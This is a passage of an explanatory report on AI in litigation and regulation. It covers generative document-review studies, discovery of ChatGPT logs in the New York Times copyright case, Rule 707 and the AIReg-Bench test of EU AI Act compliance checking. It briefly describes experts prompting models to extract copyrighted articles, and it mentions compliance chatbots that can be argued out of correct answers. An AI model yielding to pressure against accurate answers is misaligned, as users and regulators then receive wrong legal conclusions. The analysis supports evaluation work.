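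Keeling's second study compared generative review with conventional TAR on 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid industry records. To count as relevant, a document had to contain evidence that the company had obeyed, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules, not just mention opioid sales. One lawyer spent about 18 hours on the aiR review, while a team of 24 people using Relativity's older TAR tool spent 1,123 hours. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results and marked 73 as relevant.

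Keeling's *Results Are In* reports that, measured against the expert, aiR had a recall of 88 percent and the team had 64 percent. The team had higher precision, at 39 percent compared with aiR's 29 percent. The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 94 percent for aiR and from 52 to 75 percent for the team.

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the comparison was uneven. The older tool's selections counted only if a junior lawyer had also marked them relevant, while aiR's selections counted without that check. The junior lawyers had rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert considered relevant. Applying the same rule to both tools removes aiR's advantage.

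| Rule for counting a document as found | Recall of aiR | Recall of the older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Keeling's comparison: human check for the older tool only | 88% | 64% |
| Human check for both tools | 59.5% | 64% |
| No human check for either tool | 88% | 97% |

The 97 percent in the bottom row makes the older tool look better than it was, because it counts every document the tool showed the reviewers. That was about three quarters of the collection, more than any company would want to hand over. S-CAL, a decade-old method that learns from a fixed sample of human decisions, is a fairer comparison. Cormack and Grossman trained it on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, and it roughly matched aiR. At the team's pace, reading 2,000 documents would take about 60 hours. Generative review would still save labour compared with S-CAL, but much less than the 98 percent that Relativity advertises.

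Nearly everyone involved in this comparison has a stake in the result. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* promotes the study as independent, and Keeling's summary appeared on Relativity's blog. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes Cimplifi, which sells document-review services, as a neutral participant. Cormack and Grossman published the research behind S-CAL. Redgrave gave them its data, which allowed them to find the uneven comparison, but it has kept its instructions to aiR confidential. Relativity would not tell them what reviewing a larger collection would cost.

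The study's most useful finding for an outsider is that the human team's own quality check put its recall at 100 percent when the true figure was 64, as Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR*. The check used the standard method of sampling documents that the review had set aside. But when a reviewer wrongly rejected a relevant document, it was left out of the production and went back into the software as a training example, where the check could not detect the mistake. A producing party could therefore report a badly wrong recall figure in good faith.

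### Interpretation and repeatability

In *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, Cameron, an analyst at the trade publication Legal IT Insider, also makes the main objection to judging generative review by recall and precision. He argues that these figures show whether the right documents ended up in the right pile, but not whether the tool's summaries are faithful or its reasons for treating a document as privileged are correct. He adds that the same instructions can produce materially different results an hour later.

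*From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why these outputs are hard to test. Checking a generated summary can take as much work as writing one. Each summary is also different, so there is no fixed answer key for calculating an error rate. Some failures, such as a single invented citation in a court filing, are serious even if they are rare.

Ahmadia and colleagues reply that lawyers need to be able to measure a review's performance, whichever technology they use. A language model that marks documents relevant or irrelevant does the same job as a classifier, so lawyers can test it with the same random samples. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, but the argument is sound for this narrow task, and Cameron largely accepts it there. The opioid study also tested some interpretation, since reviewers had to apply a legal standard to each document.

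Repeatability matters less for simple sorting, because a random sample measures the decisions the tool actually made, even if a second run would have gone differently. It matters more when lawyers use the tool on new documents after the test. In Keeling's first study, the tool failed to process 26 documents, and running it again cleared 10 of the errors. Running a tool twice on the same sample and counting the changes would be a simple test of its consistency.

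Human reviewers are not very consistent either. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement as the number of documents that two reviewers both mark relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them marks relevant. Earlier studies of professional reviewers found agreement of only 16 to 35 percent. When a single archivist judged the same documents twice, agreement was 60 to 81 percent. A recall figure therefore measures agreement with a particular reviewer, who may be wrong.

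After finishing the sample, the expert in the opioid study looked again at 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and aiR had marked relevant. This time he could see the tool's reasons, and he changed 10 of the documents to relevant. Keeling presents this as the tool catching human mistakes. Cameron objects that no second expert checked whether the reasons were right or merely convincing. The researchers also did not test whether the tool's reasons could lead the expert to change documents he had correctly marked relevant. He kept his original view on most of the 151, so he was not simply deferring to the tool, but the study cannot settle whether the 10 changes were corrections or whether he was persuaded by wrong reasons.

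The objection still applies to summaries and chronologies. A regulator can reasonably accept a well-designed recall estimate as evidence that a developer searched its files properly, but should not treat it as evidence that the developer's AI-written summary of those files is accurate.

### What this means for cases against AI developers

In a lawsuit against a developer, the developer would normally choose the review tool, write its instructions and check its work. The company usually also does the searching when a regulator demands documents. The developer's lawyers must certify that they made a reasonable inquiry, and courts can penalise them if they did not. But the other side may never learn what share of the relevant documents the review found.

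The developer may also have built the model that reviews the documents. According to ComplexDiscovery, aiR runs on OpenAI's models through Azure, the cloud service of Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. Nothing suggests that this affected the review in *Schulte*. But if OpenAI were sued and used aiR, its own model would select which of its documents the other side could see.

The best time to ask for performance figures is before the review starts. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) makes this point in its title and describes *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the two sides agreed on rules specifically for generative review. A requesting party could ask for a random sample from the entire collection, including files that search terms or human reviewers had removed. It could also ask how many documents the tool failed to process and how it performed on spreadsheets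 and other difficult formats. Reading a sample of 1,500 documents would take only about 50 hours, at two minutes each. Ideally, the reader would not work for the developer, because recall depends heavily on who decides what is relevant.

Without such an agreement, the requesting party has to look for gaps. It can check whether replies are missing from email threads, or whether an employee who worked on a safety test appears to have written almost nothing about it. It has clearer evidence of a gap if the developer's production omits an internal message that a whistleblower or an earlier lawsuit has already revealed. Beeler found no concrete gap of this kind in *Schulte*.

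## AI systems as evidence in court

In *Schulte*, the AI tool was a way to find evidence about something else. When a lawsuit is about an AI system, the system itself is evidence. Someone has to establish what data went into the model, what outputs it has given users and how it behaves when tested.

US courts themselves do little to investigate AI systems. Each side hires experts to examine the system, and the judge or jury decides whom to believe. These experts, court-appointed experts, and judges reading the evidence may all use AI tools.

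The copyright litigation against OpenAI is the best-documented example. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using millions of its articles to build their AI models, and other news publishers later brought similar suits. The publishers allege that ChatGPT can "regurgitate" articles, or repeat them word for word. OpenAI replies that training on articles is fair use, which US copyright law permits, and that regurgitation is extremely rare. To find out how often it happens, the publishers asked for ChatGPT's logs, the records of what users typed and what the chatbot answered.

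### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

OpenAI compresses old conversations before storing them. After that, only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable, as OpenAI (2025) explained in a December objection to the court's orders. To find every conversation that mentions the Times, the company would have to decompress billions of them, so the two sides agreed to use a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

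They then disagreed about who would search the sample. OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations that matched the publishers' articles, and to describe the rest with labels from a classifier. In an *Order* of 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations. She reasoned that removing identifying details and limiting the parties' use of the material through a protective order would protect users' privacy. She also pointed to a California case in which music publishers obtained an entire sample of five million records from Anthropic. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily. Wang refused to reconsider, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

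Most of the 20 million conversations are unrelated to news. Wang still considered them relevant because they show what else people use ChatGPT for, which bears on the fair use defence. They also let the publishers calculate how common copying is and check for cases that OpenAI's search would have missed. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* could not check LinkedIn's review in this way.

The sample had to be large because the publishers were looking for something rare. Their expert had estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations would contain relevant material, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample. OpenAI had defended its own sampling proposals with Cochran's formula, a standard way to choose a sample size:

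$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

Here $p$ is the expected rate, $e$ is the acceptable margin of error and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. An expert would need about 6.4 million conversations to measure a rate of 0.006 percent to within a tenth of its value, and about 38 million for a rate of 0.001 percent.

### How an AI tool damaged the evidence

OpenAI had to remove users' personal data before handing over the sample. Its usual process deleted names, contact details and numeric identifiers. OpenAI (2025) warned in a letter to Wang that this would leave private details that do not identify anyone directly, such as a medical problem or a company's secret source code. It said it would strengthen the process if it had to hand over everything.

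OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. In a later motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI, the publishers say the company told Wang it had used an AI redaction tool and "augmented" it (News Plaintiffs, 2026). At a hearing on 15 January, Wang called the result "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work with fewer redactions (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). OpenAI delivered a new version a week later, just before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say it still hides some of their names and web addresses, which makes the logs harder to search.

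A redaction tool, like a document-review tool, can have poor recall, which leaves personal data in the logs, or poor precision, which removes harmless text. The removed text may include the newspaper's name or the copied sentence that an expert is looking for, in which case the expert's search misses the conversation and nobody can tell that it did.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could search. In May 2025 an OpenAI engineer said in a sworn statement that the company had no system for searching large sets of logs for specific content and would have to build one. The publishers say that the same engineer admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI had long been able to run such searches, and that by June 2023 it held 78 million conversations stripped of personal data. They also say that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations chosen for the sample,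 partly because it had deleted some of the originals.

OpenAI disputes this account, telling the court in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). In March, Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against regurgitation (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

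Whoever is right, the court spent many months planning around OpenAI's description of its own systems. The expertise gap concerned the mundane question of whether the company could search its own files.

### How to search 20 million conversations

OpenAI had proposed search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for identical runs of words. For example, software can split the article sentence "The mayor resigned on Tuesday after the council rejected her budget" into seven overlapping runs of five words, starting with "the mayor resigned on Tuesday" and "mayor resigned on Tuesday after", and flag any ChatGPT answer that contains one of them. Longer runs produce fewer chance matches but miss copies in which a word has changed.

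The method costs little to run and gives the same result every time, so the other side can easily check it. But it cannot find close paraphrases, and the publishers complain about close summaries as well as exact copies. A language model could look for such paraphrases and summaries.

The public record, much of which is blacked out, does not show that anyone used a language model to search or read the logs. Experts for both sides searched the sample, but the court's orders do not specify their tools. OpenAI's redaction tool is the only AI tool that the record clearly shows was used on the logs.

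Another problem is that the copying is rare, so many of a language model's flags could be wrong. If the model wrongly flagged just one conversation in 10,000, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms in the sample of 20 million. Assuming it also found every real case, 38 percent of its flags would be correct if there were 1,200 real cases, and about 1 percent if there were only 24. An expert would still have to read every flagged conversation, but there would be far fewer of these than the 20 million in the sample.

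OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, reports that the company's expert found 24 word-for-word copies in 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00012 percent. Because the count is so small, the expected number for a sample this size could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 36. OpenAI reports that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, down to 0.000002 percent. That lowest rate would mean less than half a conversation in 20 million, so the experts cannot all have been counting the same thing.

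The 20 million conversations are a sample from tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Even at OpenAI's tiny rate, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copied passages. Because of the replaced conversations, the publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all.

### Testing the model directly

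Evidence about a model's output can come from logs of what ordinary users received or from experiments that test what the model can be made to produce. OpenAI's expert asked its models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 answers. He then chose 19 articles and sent more than 9,400 prompts designed to extract them. On average, ChatGPT reproduced 2.3 percent of their content.

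Experts for three groups of publishers tried much harder, with more than 250 million prompts and some models unavailable to the public. By OpenAI's account, they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of those publishers' articles and, on average, less than 4.4 percent of the text of each. OpenAI presents this as evidence that regurgitation is negligible. But the publishers in the case are suing over 10.8 million works, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Even a small percentage of those could be many thousands of articles.

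These experiments and the logs provide evidence on different questions. If a model reproduces an article only after thousands of attempts, few users will ever see the copy, but the model may still have stored it. Whether storage or users' exposure to copies matters more is a legal question. The results of the experiments also depend on the prompts. In March 2026 OpenAI asked the court for the prompts that had led ChatGPT to copy Times articles in an exhibit to the newspaper's original complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Without them, OpenAI could not tell how hard the Times's consultant had worked to get those results.

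Both sides have asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. He had not ruled by 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### Court limits on AI tools

An expert may need the court's permission to use a language model on confidential evidence. Some AI providers keep what users upload or train new models on it. Boehning and Toal (2026) warn in *Court Extends Protective Order's AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials* that such material can be virtually impossible to get back.

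Judges have begun to use protective orders to limit the use of AI tools with confidential data. In July 2025, a federal court in Minnesota banned the parties in *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* from putting confidential data into generative AI platforms. The law firm Fredrikson points out that the ban made no exception for secure business versions. In *Morgan v. V2X* (March 2026), a Colorado court barred the use of mainstream tools, including standard ChatGPT, with confidential material. Under that order, a party may use an AI tool with such material only if the provider's contract gives the data the same protection as the order and lets the party have the data deleted.

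The Colorado court recognised that this excludes most free and cheap tools, which could disadvantage people without lawyers, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI*. It also decided that one side can find out which AI tool the other uses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk*.

These orders mainly address leaks to the public, but a lawsuit against an AI developer raises a harder problem. If the publishers analyse OpenAI's confidential files with Anthropic's or Google's models, they send OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. If they use OpenAI's models, they rely on the defendant's own product to interpret the evidence against OpenAI, and their questions pass through the defendant's computers.

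The Times has an internal tool called ChatExplorer that runs on OpenAI's models. OpenAI demanded about 82,000 logs of the tool's use as evidence that its models help journalism. Magistrate Judge Wang refused the request, and OpenAI appealed to District Judge Stein.

Protective orders in two Washington State criminal cases suggest a partial solution. According to Bush's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language*, they forbid any AI tool whose provider keeps rights to the data, unless the provider has agreed to be bound by the order. A competitor could comply by giving up those rights. The rule does not address bias in the defendant's own tool, since a defendant is usually already bound by the order. The publishers could avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on their own computers, though it might be less capable.

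### Reliability and proposed Rule 707

Before an expert can testify in a US federal court, the judge must decide whether the testimony is reliable enough. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side offering the expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
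- The expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested judging a method partly by whether anyone has tested it, how often it errs and whether specialists generally accept it.

An expert who used a judge model to find paraphrased articles would have to meet this standard. The expert could plant 200 known paraphrases among ordinary conversations and report how many the model found and how many of the ordinary conversations it wrongly flagged. Keeping the exact instructions and model version would help, because the other side needs to be able to repeat the test and providers update and retire their models.

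Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might avoid it by offering an AI tool's conclusions directly, with no expert for the other side to question. Proposed Rule 707 would let a judge admit machine-generated evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements, whenever the same evidence would fall under Rule 702 if a human witness gave it. LexBlog's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) cites the rule-makers' example of an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

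The rule would probably not cover ChatGPT's logs when the publishers offer them to show what the chatbot wrote, since nobody is asking the court to accept the chatbot's answers as true. A judge model's finding that 1,000 of the answers paraphrase Times articles is different because it is a conclusion that an expert might otherwise give.

Rule 707 is not in force. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. After the comment period, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the committee planned a small autumn conference to gather more views. Any version of the rule was then more than three years from taking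 effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Other critics fear that it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her answer to those critics is persuasive. The rule would make little difference to the OpenAI litigation because both sides have experts who must satisfy Rule 702 anyway.

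### Experts appointed by the court

Rule 702 keeps out unreliable methods but does not help a judge choose between two respectable experts who disagree. Under Rule 706, a federal judge can appoint a neutral expert. The expert must share any findings with both sides, and either side can question the expert under oath. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert. In *Oracle v. Google*, a long software copyright dispute, Judge William Alsup appointed the economist James Kearl to give an independent view on damages.

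Judges rarely appoint neutral experts, and the main filings about the ChatGPT logs describe only experts hired by the parties. A neutral engineer could have checked OpenAI's claim that it had no way to search its logs. The same engineer could have run a single search of the sample, using a method both sides had approved and showing them its error rates. It would be hard to find someone who understands these systems well but has no ties to a company that builds them.

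A judge can also appoint a technical adviser, who explains jargon and theory but gives no evidence. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court approved this arrangement on the understanding that the adviser would not bring new facts into the case. Because advisers are not witnesses, the parties may not be able to cross-examine them.

### Judges who use language models

Judges and their staff can now use chatbots for similar help. In July 2025, the Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance that permits them to use AI tools but warns against delegating core judicial work, such as deciding cases, and tells them to verify whatever the tools produce. The guidance for judges in England and Wales says AI tools may be useful for summarising text but are a poor way to find new information that a judge cannot verify.

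In the same month, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order pausing a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law and relied on statements from four people whose testimony was not in the court file. Wingate replaced it after the state's lawyers pointed out the errors. In an October letter to Senator Charles Grassley, he explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that the court had published the draft before the usual checks.

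Wingate's staff should have caught these errors by comparing the draft with the file. A true fact from outside the file can be harder to notice, and it is also a problem because US judges must generally decide cases on evidence the parties have presented and had a chance to challenge. Rule 201 lets a judge accept facts without evidence only if they are beyond reasonable dispute, and a party can ask to be heard on them.

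So a judge in the OpenAI case could reasonably ask a language model to explain n-gram matching, then check the explanation against the experts' reports. But if the judge asked it how often ChatGPT copies news articles, the answer might come from a blog post or one side's press release, or be made up, and neither side could cross-examine the source.

A judge who asked ChatGPT for a Times article would be running a private experiment, with prompts that neither side had seen. The judge would also be testing the wrong system, because the dispute covers conversations from as early as 2022, and OpenAI has since changed its models and added a filter to block copied text.

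## Checking developers' documentation against the law

Courts usually examine an AI system after something has gone wrong. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must document in advance how their high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, meet the Act's requirements. Officials could give a language model this documentation and the relevant part of the Act, and ask whether the system complies.

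### Who checks a high-risk system

The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market its provider. This may be a large developer such as Google, or a small firm that has built a hiring tool on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the Act requires in the documentation, starting with the system's purpose, its versions, and the hardware and software it works with. According to a copy of the Act on Springlex (2024), the provider should also explain the system's limitations, its algorithms and data, how it trained and tested the system, and how it manages risks.

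Often no outsider checks this file before the system goes on sale. The Act lists high-risk uses, including biometrics, hiring, education and credit scoring. Of the listed systems, only biometric ones, such as those that identify people by their faces, can currently require an outside assessor. Providers of the other listed systems assess themselves. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through whatever assessment the law on that product requires. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, are independent organisations that a national authority has approved.

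National authorities can still demand full access later to a high-risk system's documentation and the data sets used to train and test it, according to the text of Article 74 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. They can see the source code only if they give reasons and need it for their assessment, among other conditions. Authorities can exercise their powers remotely, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page.

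The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives similar powers to the EU's AI Office. The Office now supervises most systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can informally ask a company for information, and the company may decline but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The Office can also issue a binding decision and add a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to give them access to a system and explain it.

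Public bodies that enforce equality law and other fundamental rights can now get a system's documentation from the market surveillance authority in machine-readable form if they need it for their work. This format suits AI tools particularly well.

None of this documentation is compulsory yet. The requirements for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities. Systems already on the market by the new dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public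 authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Authorities therefore have about a year to test AI tools before the first files become compulsory, but they have very few real files to test them on.

### How a language model scores a file

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) is the first public test of how well language models check documentation against the Act. The model receives a short description of an AI system, the text of one article of the Act and an excerpt from the documentation that deals with that article. It must judge by that article alone and ignore any claims about compliance in the documentation. It then scores the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and briefly explains why the score is neither higher nor lower.

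One of the test cases is SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, a fictional system that predicts hazards on city roads. Under Article 10, training data must, among other things, represent the places and people a system will affect. In the documentation, SafeRoute's provider admits that most of its data came from affluent central districts. Outlying areas, many of them poorer, had about 35 percent of the road network but supplied less than 12 percent of the accident and incident reports. As a result, the system underestimated the risk of incidents there by an average of 17 percent. The provider gave the data from these areas more weight and tried to generate artificial data, but neither solved the problem, so it put a warning in the manual.

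Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave this excerpt a 3. Its explanation was that the provider had measured and documented the bias thoroughly but had not fixed it, and that a warning might not be enough for a high-risk system. Three legal experts gave it a 2, a 3 and a 3, for much the same reasons. A simple checklist would have done worse here, because the excerpt would have passed just for having a section on bias.

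### How closely models match legal experts

Providers rarely publish this kind of documentation, so Marino and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate it. The model first described fictional systems for eight high-risk uses, including exam monitoring, hiring and emergency dispatch. It then proposed ways each system might break one of five articles, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, it wrote the documentation. The researchers steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards subtle violations.

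Six people with legal training, two of them qualified lawyers, scored the excerpts. Three of them read each excerpt, which was meant to take about 20 minutes, and the researchers used their median score as the reference answer.

The experts often disagreed. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement the researchers observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement they would expect from randomly shuffled scores. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts reached 0.651, so their scores disagreed about 35 percent as much as shuffled scores would. One excerpt, for example, received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Marino and colleagues call this moderate agreement, too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one consistently harsh and the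 other consistently generous. Without them, alpha would be 0.786.

To compare each model with the experts' median, the researchers used weighted kappa, which has a similar form:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of excerpts that the experts scored $i$ and the model scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. Because the formula squares the difference between the scores, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

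Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest kappa of the ten models, at 0.863, so its weighted disagreement with the experts was about 14 percent of what chance would produce. It matched the experts' median score on 72 of the 120 excerpts and was within one point on all but seven.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as experts | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
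| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

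Gemini's 0.863 and the experts' 0.651 measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the model is more reliable than a lawyer. The model's score is compared with a median, which smooths out any one person's harshness or generosity, while the experts' figure includes all of that variation.

The researchers also ran a fairer comparison on 60 of the excerpts. For each of the three human experts, they checked whether a model's scores were at least as close to the other two experts' scores as that expert's own scores were. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this test for all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none. So the best models of 2025 did about as well as an additional legally trained reader, at least on these documents.

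No public scores appear to exist for models released since then. Newer models would probably do better, but scores on this benchmark have little room left to rise. A model that understood the Act better than the experts did would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

### What lenient scoring does to a regulator

The direction of a model's errors matters as much as their number. OpenAI's o3 mini gave higher scores than the experts did to 65 of the 120 excerpts and lower scores to only two. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave higher scores to 12 and lower scores to 36.

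Suppose a regulator treats a score of 4 or 5 as a pass. Marino and colleagues report each model's F1 score for this decision, which combines the precision $P$ and recall $R$ of its passes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

o3 mini's F1 was 0.736. It almost never scored below the experts, so it must have passed nearly every excerpt that they passed. $R$ is therefore close to 1 and $P$ is about 0.6, which means the experts' median would have failed roughly 40 percent of the excerpts that o3 mini passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have wrongly passed 12 at most.

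As with document sorting, a regulator may not notice what a lenient model misses. For example, the regulator might receive 1,000 files, of which 200 describe a violation, and have staff read only the files that the model fails. If the model wrongly passes half of the 200, staff will never see those 100 violations.

To make GPT-4o stricter, Marino and colleagues asked it for "harsh but fair" scores. Its average score fell from 0.46 points above the experts' to 0.13 above. But its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, because it became worse at telling good excerpts from bad ones.

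Raising the pass mark might work better. GPT-4o ranked the excerpts in nearly the same order as the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.842, against 0.856 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's main fault was that its scores were too high overall. A regulator could therefore send files that score 4 to a human as well, though it would need a set of expert-scored files to choose the right pass mark.

The regulator should also read a random sample of the files that passed, as lawyers do with the documents that a review tool sets aside. In the example above, the lenient model would pass about 900 files, and a sample of 100 would contain about 11 violations. If the model had wrongly passed only 20 violations, the sample would contain two or three. At a day per file, a small team could read the sample in a few weeks.

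Giving the model the text of the law also helps. Without it, GPT-4o's kappa fell to 0.654 and its scores became even more generous. Specialised legal training did not make up for a weaker model. Saul-54B, an open model adapted for legal work, reached only 0.596, below all ten general-purpose models.

### From invented documents to real ones

The experts found the invented documents fairly convincing, and 77 percent of their plausibility scores were a 4 or 5. But each excerpt is short and deals with a single article, so the relevant facts are close together. In a real file, a claim about accuracy might appear in one document and the test results that contradict it in another. The benchmark also reduces each assessment to one question and one answer, while compliance professionals whom Marino and colleagues interviewed described assessments as long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators.

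A bigger problem is that the researchers told gpt-4.1-mini not to write violations that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation. This makes sense for a benchmark, because the experts need something to judge, but it means that a careful reader can find every violation in the text. SafeRoute's provider admits that its data is skewed and supplies the percentages. A real provider with the same data might write only that it had collected millions of incident reports from 25 districts. A model checking that file would have much less evidence of a violation and might well give it a 4 or 5.

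So the benchmark shows that good models can recognise a violation that a provider describes, but it provides no evidence on how they handle one that the provider conceals. Neither a model nor a human can tell from the documentation alone whether a provider has concealed a violation, so officials would have to use their other powers. For instance, they could obtain SafeRoute's training data and count the incident reports by district, or test the system itself. A language model could still help by listing the claims that most need checking and the data needed to check them.

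The law is also unsettled, because courts have not yet interpreted these articles and the technical standards that will detail their requirements are unfinished. Marino and colleagues describe their benchmark as a snapshot from September 2025. Since then, the amendments have moved Article 10's rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias into a new Article 4a. A regulator would need to give its tool the current text and have staff rescore their test files when the law changed.

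Evidence from tools already in use is less encouraging than the benchmark. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public tools that help companies work out what the Act requires of them. Most are online questionnaires with fixed rules, and two are chatbots. One comes from the European Commission, and another had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

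None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before reaching a legal conclusion. Ten covered the rules that determine which systems are banned or high-risk, but only four or five covered each of the detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as data quality and human oversight. These requirements are harder to check with a questionnaire because they call for evidence.

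The chatbots were also inconsistent. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot dropped a wrong answer after the user objected. A company could likewise argue a chatbot out of a correct answer. These are individual examples, so they do not show how often such errors occur.

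These tools serve companies, but they also affect regulators. Tao and colleagues warn that a company can omit facts or reword its answers until it gets a favourable result. They also expect auditors to find inaccuracies harder to spot as AI makes professional-looking documentation easier to write. If a regulator screens files with a publicly available model, a provider can run the same model on its drafts and keep editing until they pass. Some of this editing would be useful, because the provider might find and fix a real fault. But it could also learn which admissions lower its score and delete them. A regulator can make this harder by keeping its exact instructions to the model secret and changing models from time to time.

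### Computational compliance

Marino, the lead researcher on AIReg-Bench, also thinks the whole process should eventually be automatic. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that human assessors will not be able to keep up with AI systems, however much companies spend on them. One estimate cited in AIReg-Bench puts an assessment at up to two and a half days. At that pace, 1,000 assessments would take one person more than 11 years of work. AI systems may also combine dozens of models from different suppliers and change constantly, so an assessment can be out of date by the time someone finishes it.

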